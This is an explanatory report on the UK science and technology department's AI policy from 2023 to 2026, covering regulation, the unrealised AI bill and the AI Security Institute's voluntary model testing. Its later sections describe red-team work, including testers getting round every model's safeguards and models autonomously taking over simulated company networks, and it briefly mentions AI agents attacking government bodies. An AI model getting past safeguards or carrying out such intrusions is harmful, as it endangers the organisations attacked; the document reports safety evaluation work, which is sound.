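# The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and its AI policy, 2023 to 2026

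## What the department was, and how it was created and broken up

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the British ministry responsible for artificial intelligence policy from February 2023 to July 2026. It also distributed the government's main research budget, oversaw telecoms and online safety, and from 2024 ran the government's digital services. Andy Burnham abolished it in his first days as prime minister, and its staff and duties went to three other departments.

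The department did three different jobs on AI. It asked existing regulators to deal with AI under the powers they already had, an approach it set out in a March 2023 white paper (a government document that proposes policy and has no legal force). It tested frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, made by a small number of companies) through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. It also promoted AI investment and use, mainly through the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. Hardly any of this was statutory (set out in an Act of Parliament and therefore enforceable). No AI law followed the white paper, and AISI tested models by agreement with the companies.

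### Why Sunak created it

Before 2023, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) was responsible for science and research, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) was responsible for telecoms, data and online safety. On 7 February 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, replaced BEIS with an energy department, a business and trade department and DSIT, and moved most of DCMS's digital work to DSIT. According to Civil Service World's *Sunak breaks up BEIS and ‘refocuses’ DCMS*, BEIS had lasted six and a half years. The National Audit Office's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025) adds that a few DSIT teams came from the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates government.

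Heloise Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, traces the decision to create DSIT to Sunak's aim of making the UK a "science and technology superpower" by 2030. The idea was partly to put the path from university research to new businesses under one minister. James Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, describes DSIT as an attempt to have science and technology represented directly in cabinet, rather than through a department with other priorities.

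The new ministry also inherited three bodies that had dealt with AI. The Office for AI, which the business and culture departments had run jointly, moved in whole and had merged into the department's ordinary AI policy staff by early 2024. The AI Council, a committee of outside experts that had advised ministers since 2019, ended in 2023. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the culture department had set up in 2018 to advise on the responsible use of data and AI, lost its outside advisory board in 2023. In February 2024 it was renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team of civil servants within the department.

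### Ministers

Four people led DSIT as secretary of state in under three and a half years. Michelle Donelan held the post from February 2023 until the Conservatives lost the July 2024 general election, and Chloe Smith covered her maternity leave from April to July 2023. Labour's Peter Kyle succeeded Donelan and served until Prime Minister Keir Starmer moved him to the business department in September 2025. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle and stayed until July 2026, when, as DIGIT reported, Burnham dismissed her in the reshuffle that ended the department.

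Below them, the minister for AI was Viscount Camrose from March 2023, Feryal Clark from July 2024, and Kanishka Narayan from September 2025. All three were parliamentary under-secretaries, the lowest ministerial rank. Camrose was responsible for intellectual property as well as AI. Clark (2025) signed letters as minister for "AI and Digital Government", a title that reflected the department's growth by then.

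### The 2024 enlargement

In July 2024 the new Labour government moved three digital teams from the Cabinet Office into DSIT. The oldest, the Government Digital Service (GDS), dates from 2011 and had become known for putting public services online. The other two were the Central Digital and Data Office, which set digital strategy across departments, and the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for the public sector. DSIT said that uniting this work would give people one way to log in to government services and remove obstacles to sharing data between public bodies. Kyle had signalled the move before the election, according to Mark Say's *Government digital functions move to DSIT*. In January 2025 DSIT merged the first two teams under the GDS name, and the Incubator later joined them.

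Before the enlargement, DSIT had mostly made policy and distributed research money. Afterwards, it was also supposed to change how every other department worked, which it seems to have found hard. MPs on the Commons committee that oversaw DSIT concluded in 2026 that delays from the move, together with shifting priorities, had "hamstrung" the government's digital plans. Sam Trendall (2026), in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, quotes their view that the Cabinet Office should have housed the digital centre all along. They did not recommend reversing the move, which they thought unrealistic so late in the parliament.

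In its final accountability statement, DSIT (2026) listed further transfers into the department: government cyber security in June 2025, the broadband agency Building Digital UK in November, responsibility for severe space weather in December, and the UK Space Agency in April 2026. It published the statement on 14 July 2026, about a week before the department was broken up.

### Money and staff

DSIT controlled rather little of its spending directly. It spent £14.2 billion in the financial year 2024-25, according to the National Audit Office, of which £10.02 billion, or about 70%, went through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national agency that funds university and other research. The core department spent £3.1 billion and had 2,974 full-time-equivalent staff, up from 2,576 a year earlier, mostly because of the transfers. One of the department's five main groups covered AI, under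 a director general who was responsible for AISI and "AI opportunities".

The department also spent £735.5 million less than the estimate Parliament had approved. Most of this, about £454 million, was in annually managed expenditure, the Treasury's label for volatile spending that departments cannot easily control, and exchange-rate movements were the largest single cause. The remaining sum, roughly £281 million, was in the ordinary budgets for running costs and investment, and is the better measure of money DSIT planned to use and did not.

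The budget was due to rise to £16.4 billion in 2025-26. Much of the growth was for the UK's membership of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and Copernicus, its Earth observation programme. UKRI's allocation was to fall by £1.1 billion. In March 2025 the department and its agencies had £21.7 billion in commitments that they could not cancel, about a third of their budget for the following years. These commitments would pass to whoever took over DSIT's functions.

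### Where each function went

On 21 July 2026 Baroness Smith of Basildon, the leader of the House of Lords, told Parliament in a written statement that the government would redistribute DSIT's functions. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) gave the details a day later. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* added an internal list of teams, which DSIT confirmed to the magazine. The table combines these sources with what ministers told MPs in September.

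| Function | Home before DSIT | Home since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | Business and culture departments, jointly | Cabinet Office |
| Public-sector AI adoption | Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office |
| AISI | None (DSIT founded it) | Cabinet Office |
| AI growth, innovation and infrastructure | Business and culture departments | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Research funding, space and life sciences | Business department | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
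| GDS, with the Incubator for AI | Cabinet Office | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Online safety and telecoms | Culture department | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |

Dunlop calls most of this a return to the arrangements before DSIT, which is right for science and online safety. It is not true of AI strategy, which had never been run from the centre of government, or of GDS, which came from the Cabinet Office but went to the culture department.

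Press accounts in the first week disagreed about which departments were taking over AI work. Ball, relying on the GDS co-founder Tom Loosemore, reported that AI adoption was going to the business department and the Incubator to the culture department. Computer Weekly quoted Donna Phillips of the Royal Statistical Society, who worried that responsibility for AI in general was moving to the business department. The fact sheet is clear that the Cabinet Office took responsibility for AI adoption in the public sector, along with AI strategy and AISI.

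Some of the confusion probably arose because the business department did keep a share of AI policy. On 8 September ministers from the three receiving departments wrote to the Commons Science and Technology Committee, whose *Machinery of government changes* (2026) file includes the letter. According to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), they confirmed that the Cabinet Office has overall AI strategy while the business department retains AI policy on growth, innovation and infrastructure. Loosemore's "AI adoption" therefore most likely meant adoption by private firms. The business department also took the Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million DSIT venture to back British AI.

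The Incubator's new home is less certain, since the Cabinet Office did not name it in the fact sheet. But Dunlop points out that it had already become part of GDS, which went to the culture department, so it probably moved too. That would be slightly odd, because the Cabinet Office leads on getting AI into public services, but the government's own team for building such tools would work for another department.

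Narayan kept the AI brief and was promoted to minister of state, working across the Cabinet Office and the business department. He attends cabinet but is not a full member. An AI Taskforce at the centre of government now drives overall strategy. Sir Patrick Vallance, who had just resigned as science minister, chairs the taskforce, according to *After DSIT*, an analysis by the Institute of Directors, a business membership body.

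### The arguments for and against

The government justified the change by saying that technology and innovation are the foundation of all industry, culture and public services, "not separate sectors of our economy", and so belong in every department's work. Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, made the same argument in the Lords. Jonathan Reynolds, who leads the enlarged business department, argued that combining research with business and trade would turn more British inventions into products.

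That reasoning fits the science budget better than it fits AI. Moving research next to industrial policy embeds it in something broader, but moving AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office concentrates them. Baroness Smith justified the AI move separately, saying that AI is changing so much that it needs a "whole-of-government approach from the centre". Both approaches are defensible, but they conflict, and the government applied both to AI when it left AI growth and infrastructure with the business department.

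The decision may also have had an unstated motive. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department* reported, citing unnamed sources, that it began inside the Cabinet Office. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told the paper that senior officials there had resented losing their digital teams in 2024. If the Cabinet Office wanted those teams back, it did not get them, because GDS went elsewhere.

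Dunlop's first argument against the closure is its cost. New IT, aligning civil servants' pay and lost working time can bring the bill for a reorganisation to hundreds of millions of pounds, though she gives no estimate for this one. DSIT had also only just got through the disruption of being set up, so the government paid for that disruption and then closed the department as it began to work.

Her second objection is loss of focus, since all three receiving departments have wider briefs than DSIT had. Johnson put it more bluntly, saying that science and AI must compete with workers' rights and steel inside a business department. But DSIT's annual budget was about £14 billion, while the old business and trade department's was about £4 billion, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*. A minister is unlikely to ignore the larger part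 of the combined budget, although most of that money is for research and little of it relates to AI policy.

The hardest objection to answer is that responsibility is now split. DSIT could consider AI alongside computing infrastructure, data policy and the government's own use of technology. Narayan now has duties in two departments, and neither contains GDS. Dunlop doubts that a place at the centre of government will make up for this, because GDS struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office. Ball, however, credits GDS's early success to the Cabinet Office's power to push reluctant departments along. Either way, it is difficult to see what GDS gains from the culture department, which Ball describes as having little political weight.

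Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, listed DSIT's problems as low morale, constant restructuring, doubts about leadership, slow progress in important policy areas and too much deference to American technology companies and AI hype. Computer Weekly noted that the department had a long run of interim leaders and struggled to win support from the rest of government, and Dunlop concedes that it lacked clout at first. These are real failings, but few of them are reasons to abolish the department. Abolition adds another restructuring, and nothing in the new arrangement makes ministers less reliant on American firms. The move to the centre might fix the problem of weak influence over other departments, at least for AI strategy.

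The former Conservative minister John Redwood (2026) offered the closure "one cheer" in *The abolition of a department*. He expected the government to recreate the same posts elsewhere and doubted that overheads would fall.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, saw merit in embedding technology across government but objected to how ministers went about it. Tevye Markson (2026), in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, reported that she wrote to the three departments in August because ministers had still not confirmed which teams were going where, a decision that affected thousands of civil servants. She asked for a reply by 21 August and received it on 8 September. According to MLex, a small number of policy areas and corporate functions had still not been assigned to a department, and ministers expected to assign them by the end of that month.

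In July, the Business and Trade Committee (2026), another group of MPs, asked to meet AISI. On 7 September it complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that nobody had confirmed the request until that week. The move to the Cabinet Office may have caused the delay, since the two coincided, but the timing does not prove it.

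## Regulation through existing regulators, and the AI bill that did not come

On 29 March 2023, seven weeks after it was created, DSIT published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which proposed regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A chatbot for customers of an online clothes shop, for example, carries different risks from a similar chatbot that helps to diagnose patients. DSIT thought the regulators already working in those fields could best judge the risks.

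It therefore avoided a strict legal definition of AI. It identified two features that cause trouble for regulators: AI systems learn patterns from data, and people often cannot follow those patterns; and some systems can make decisions without a person's continuing control. Each regulator could use these features to define AI for its own field.

### How the system was supposed to work

DSIT gave the regulators five principles to apply:

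- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work reliably, and the people responsible for them should keep checking for risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how it reaches decisions.
- **Fairness:** AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
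- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from its developer to its user.
- **Contestability and redress:** people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

A regulator would decide which of these mattered in its field, publish guidance on how they fitted with existing law, and enforce that law with the powers it already had. If several regulators covered the same use of AI, they would write joint guidance.

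DSIT promised to support the existing regulators from the centre. It would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look for risks that no regulator covered, help companies test new products under regulators' supervision, and check whether the arrangement was working. It rejected a new AI regulator because it thought one would cause "complexity and confusion" and get in the way of the existing ones.

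The principles were not binding, so regulators could decide how far to apply them, companies had no new obligations, and people harmed by AI had no new rights. Donelan argued that legislating too early would burden businesses and slow the government's response to new technology. DSIT expected to introduce a legal duty later for regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, unless the voluntary version worked well enough. The duty would require regulators to show that they had considered each principle, though they could still decide to do nothing.

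Some regulators had already told DSIT that they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles. This was a serious problem because the system depended entirely on regulators. DSIT responded by monitoring the problem, and no government has since introduced the duty on regulators to consider the principles.

### The February 2024 response

DSIT confirmed the plan on 6 February 2024 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the public consultation. Computer Weekly reported that ministers again declined to write an AI law, arguing that this kept Britain more agile than its competitors. They offered regulators £10 million to build their AI skills, part of a package of more than £100 million, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government publishes response to AI Regulation White Paper* (2024). They also asked regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30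 April, according to the legal news service Mondaq. DSIT published the replies online a day after that deadline in *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024).

The plans usefully showed the public what each regulator intended, but they could not extend a regulator's powers, and £10 million was a small sum to share among so many bodies. In *The UK's Agile, Sector-Specific Approach to AI Regulation Is Promising*, Ayesha Bhatti liked the general approach but was unsure that regulators had the resources to carry it out.

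The more important change concerned frontier AI. Ministers accepted that AI would eventually require legislation, and for the first time they raised the possibility of binding rules for the most capable general-purpose systems. They would introduce such rules only if existing safeguards were inadequate and existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. They would also have to doubt that all the companies concerned would keep to voluntary measures, and be confident that new rules would not unduly harm innovation or competition. These tests were reasonable, but they had no threshold or deadline, so a minister who did not want to legislate could nearly always find one that was not yet met.

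### A hiring tool and a general-purpose model

The system works quite differently for different kinds of AI. In the white paper, DSIT used the example of a fictional firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants. The software might learn from past hiring decisions and reject women more often than equally qualified men. The Equality Act 2010, overseen by the Equality and Human Rights Commission, already prohibits this kind of discrimination. Data protection law, overseen by the Information Commissioner's Office, already requires the firm to handle applicants' data fairly. DSIT wanted the two regulators to write joint guidance with the inspectorate for employment agencies on how to check for bias, what to tell applicants and how a rejected applicant could complain. An applicant can also sue, though none of this is quick.

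An American company could release a general-purpose model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. The Information Commissioner can ask about personal data in its training, but no regulator is responsible for assessing whether the model is too dangerous to release. If a British energy supplier later connects the model to its systems, the energy regulator can question the supplier about that use but has no authority over the developer.

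Narayan largely confirmed this in February 2026, in evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which regulators could block an AI system if they found serious risks in its design. He cited the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions for automated decisions about people, and said that in most other areas regulators check compliance after release. Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which need approval before sale. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet, and that AISI made up for the lack of an approval system by testing models before release. However, AISI has no legal power to require these tests.

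Onwurah then asked about the review of gaps in AI regulation that a Commons committee had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had "not seen a single look" at the question across the board. DSIT had looked for gaps one harm at a time and had found a gap in the rules for chatbots. He could not say whether regulators outside DSIT's responsibility had done the same.

Finding such gaps was one of the central jobs DSIT gave itself in the white paper. Nearly three years later, it had apparently not done this for the economy as a whole, so ministers had little basis for saying whether the voluntary system was working.

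### The promised law

Before it came to power, Labour promised to regulate general-purpose models. Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, collected the promises in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025). In its 2024 manifesto, the party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Kyle said that year that Labour would put the existing voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and make frontier AI companies release their safety data.

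The government weakened its wording almost at once. In the King's Speech of July 2024, where the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models, and it did not list an AI bill. On 26 July, Kyle said he remained committed to legislation and would "shortly launch a consultation" on it.

Kyle never introduced the AI bill. By June 2025 he was planning a wider bill that would also cover copyright, which meant waiting for another parliamentary session. That summer Vallance restated the government's commitment in the same words Kyle had used a year earlier. Olney asked in a written question when the consultation would appear, and got a general statement about working with regulators. When Kendall took over in September, there was still no draft. According to Onwurah, Kendall later promised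 MPs legislation to fill any gaps in AI regulation, but in February 2026 Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had seen no reason to change AISI's status and would keep the question under review.

Britain had also yet to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international agreement on the subject, which it had signed about 18 months before that hearing. Narayan said the government was still working out whether to extend the convention's obligations to private companies.

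Labour did keep the promise in the other half of its manifesto sentence, to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Narayan has since taken credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. He also told the committee that developers face specific criminal liability over models that can produce child sexual abuse material. The government sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots it did not cover. In each case ministers could point to an identifiable harm and often to victims. Writing a law of that kind for frontier models is much harder, because the worst harms have not happened yet and nobody knows exactly what form they would take.

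### The case for a bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, made the first detailed proposal in November 2023 with a private member's bill (one proposed by an individual MP or peer, which rarely becomes law without government support). It would have written the white paper's principles into law and created an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and look for gaps in regulation. The Lords passed the bill, but it fell when Parliament closed for the 2024 election, and Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025. It would mostly have strengthened the existing system, which had no binding rules for the most powerful models. By the end of 2025, more than 100 MPs and peers were supporting a campaign for such rules by the advocacy group ControlAI.

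In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel companies to hand over models for testing, set conditions for their release and step in when it found harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute praised AISI's technical skill but complained that AISI could identify a risk that no one had the power to act on.

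The argument became more urgent that autumn, after AI agents from American companies attacked government bodies in several countries and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban the development of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass people and escape their control. Sobel meant the ban as a first step towards international rules. The government refused to support the bill, saying it was not the "right approach", but was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A week later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to change his mind, but No 10 refused again (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

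Narayan was more open about other measures. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee to match the enlarged business department, published the fullest case for legislation on 18 November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed ten gaps. Nobody has defined how much risk is acceptable. Companies need not give AISI access to a model, have their safety claims independently verified, or report serious incidents. No one can order them to halt a release, which matters most for open-weight models because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The MPs also wanted controls on how companies use powerful models internally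 before release, and better protection for whistleblowers.

They recommended specific rules for known risks, together with a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The duty would help where a specific rule came too late, because developers would have to consider dangers that Parliament had not foreseen. It would also be vague, and the courts might take years to settle what it required.

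### Why ministers said no

The best argument against a bill is that Britain needs AI companies' models more than the companies need Britain. Reynolds made this case to the BBC on 6 December 2026, saying that a legal duty to test models before release would be counter-productive because companies might respond by keeping their best models out of the country. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that officials also feared AISI might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Reynolds denied that the government could simply "pass a law and these risks will go away", as Corbett (2026) reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

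The worry has some basis. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that compared releases with those in the United States. Companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK, which had no AI law, and 11% in the EU, which has one. If the law explains the whole difference, which is doubtful, it affected about one release in 25. That is a real but fairly small loss, unless the affected models are the ones people most want.

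Byrne replied that Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain wherever its developer is based. He is right about the law, as Parliament does this for cars and medicines. That does not settle whether the companies would accept the terms, and his own committee conceded that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. The ministers' position also has a weakness, because the access they want to protect by avoiding a law is voluntary and companies can withdraw it at any time.

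### Had Britain already banned superintelligence?

Narayan claimed at Labour's 2026 conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Britain did not have the energy or data centres to build such a system, he said, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

Lawyers disputed the second point. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A developer may train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer has probably not committed a crime. Copyright therefore makes training in Britain expensive and legally risky, but does not amount to a ban.

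Developers can also easily avoid it by training abroad. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the picture agency Getty Images' case against the developer Stability AI, the closest thing to a test in the British courts. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence of training in the UK.

The point about infrastructure is stronger as a description of Britain in 2026. But the government was trying to end the shortage of data centres, which was not a legal restriction on development. A frontier model can also be developed in more than one country. Narayan himself had told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that many of the people behind Google's Gemini models work in London. Sobel's ban on development could have applied to such work, if it ever reached superintelligence, wherever the computers were.

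The campaigners mainly worry about models that companies build elsewhere and people in Britain then use, so Narayan's claim would not have answered them even if he had been right on both counts. He seems to have accepted this within days, saying in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island".

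### The position in December 2026

In the same speech Narayan promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He did not say what would make legislation necessary, and he announced no AI bill. In a written statement to Parliament that day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), he said the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. The measures he listed were better cyber defences for government, a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as energy and health.

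That last item may matter most. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith, who opposed the amendment, thought it went much further. She argued that if an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. If she is right, the American company in the earlier example would become answerable to British ministers, but only for cyber risks and only after an essential service had adopted its model. How far the power extends will depend on the detailed rules. The bill had still not become law on 30 November.

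On that day Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He proposed four guardrails, which his office published in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), a statement by the Prime Minister's Office:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
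- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham wants other governments to agree to these in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The second and third overlap with the gaps that Byrne's committee had listed less than a fortnight before. But the MPs wanted legal duties, while Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. In *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, Khan (2026) objected that "principles are not laws" and noted that the government had recently refused to commit to an AI bill or a regulator.

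Six days later Reynolds ruled out a legal duty to test models before release. Reynolds objected to one country acting alone, so this is compatible with Burnham's third guardrail if governments agree the rules together. But Burnham has not said whether the compact would be binding, or what Britain would do if the United States or China refused to sign. The government has committed to passing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but has not committed to a frontier AI bill.

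## Testing frontier models by agreement with the companies

Without a frontier AI law, DSIT depended on voluntary pre-release testing, in which outside experts examine a model before the company releases it to customers. The government built a testing body good enough that most companies continued to take part.

### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding. In June it appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly argued for slowing the race to build very powerful AI. Ministers at first wanted the taskforce both to help Britain build and use large AI models and to study their dangers. Hogarth concentrated on the dangers, and in September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. He said the department had employed one frontier AI researcher when he arrived. He recruited from universities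 and AI companies, and by the end of October he said the team had about 150 years of combined research experience.

Sunak announced on 12 June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. He did not say how early the access would be, or what would happen if a company withdrew its commitment.

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. DSIT published two papers in the week before. *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* set out how the technology might cause harm, through deliberate misuse, damage to society or people losing control of it. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed practices that companies could adopt, such as deciding in advance which dangerous abilities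 would make them stop and add protections.

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but took on no specific obligations. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before and after release. Sunak also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as chair, and promised to maintain its funding for the rest of the decade if it could show it needed the money.

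### Agreements with scientists, America and the companies

The countries at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI and chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. AISI staff coordinated the work. Bengio's group published an interim version in May 2024, a full one in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. They summarised the evidence and the disagreements among experts, and deliberately made no policy recommendations.

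On 1 April 2024 Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding, which was not legally binding. Their two institutes would share methods, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test. Later that year, the institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. This was a stronger promise than any made at Bletchley, but each company set its own limits and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

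In April 2024, ten months after Sunak announced the promise of early access, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let AISI test a model before release. Anthropic did so that June.

### How a test works

The company usually gives AISI's researchers access to the unreleased model but keeps the underlying files. For tests of dangerous skills, it may also switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. AISI can then measure what the model could do if someone later got round the safeguards. In separate tests, AISI's specialists attack the safeguards to see how long they hold.

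The simplest tests are sets of questions with known answers, for example in chemistry or biology. In longer tests, the model works as an agent inside a simulated computer network, with a goal and a set of software tools. AISI also compares how well beginners perform a task with and without a model's help.

AISI gives its findings to the company, which can fix problems before release, and to the parts of government that need them, such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. AISI publishes only some of its findings, sometimes much later. It does not certify models as safe, and it cannot force a company to hand one over. The company decides whether to release a model, even if AISI thinks the model is too dangerous.

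Timing therefore matters a lot. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model in the same week that OpenAI released it, in early September 2026. If all the testing took place that week, OpenAI had very little time to act on any serious findings.

### The change of name

On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed the body the AI Security Institute. He gave it a new team on criminal misuse, covering chemical weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. DSIT said the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

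Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. He asked who would deal with such harms if AISI did not, and warned that neglecting them could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Kyle replied that AISI's work "won't change" and that a sharper focus on security would protect citizens from people who wanted to use AI against them.

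Kyle's two claims are hard to reconcile. Sunak founded the institute to study risks "from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme, so dropping bias narrowed its purpose, even if few of its staff had to change their work. There is a reasonable case for the narrower remit. Existing regulators already have powers over discrimination, as the white paper's recruitment example showed, while nobody else in government was testing whether a model could help make a weapon. DSIT did not make that case very clearly, and it did not tell Birtwistle where the work on bias would go.

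The same week, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit. The government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. The refusal and the new name made Britain look closer to the Trump administration's view of AI, though ministers gave separate reasons for each.

### What the tests found

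In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI said that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Safeguards were also improving, but unevenly. AISI's testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined, but the time they needed to get help with biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

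AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete, measured roughly by how long a human expert would take. In May 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, as Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*. That is more than fivefold growth in a year. AISI's earlier estimate, in the *Trends Report*, was a doubling every eight months, or slightly less than threefold growth in a year. The newest models were well above even the faster trend. AISI measured this on what it calls a "narrow cyber suite", so the results are better evidence about particular skills than about whole attacks on real organisations.

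AISI tests whether models can carry out complete cyberattacks on simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. AISI then built harder ranges, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI deliberately included no way in. The US security firm SpecterOps helped to build Zero Energy, and the NCSC helped to review its defences.

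AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models had taken control of the target systems in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. That model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Twelve successes in 12 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about a fifth, but even that rate would give defenders little protection, because an attacker could pay another $168 and try again.

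The test had real limits, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance.
- The network had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond.
- One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
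- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.
- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The setup error is the most awkward of these, because it weakens the claim that the models beat the defences as designed. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed all its attempts, so the network was not trivial, and AISI thinks that better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could have improved the results. The result is good evidence of a large advance since April, but much weaker evidence of what would happen to a well-run company with an active security team.
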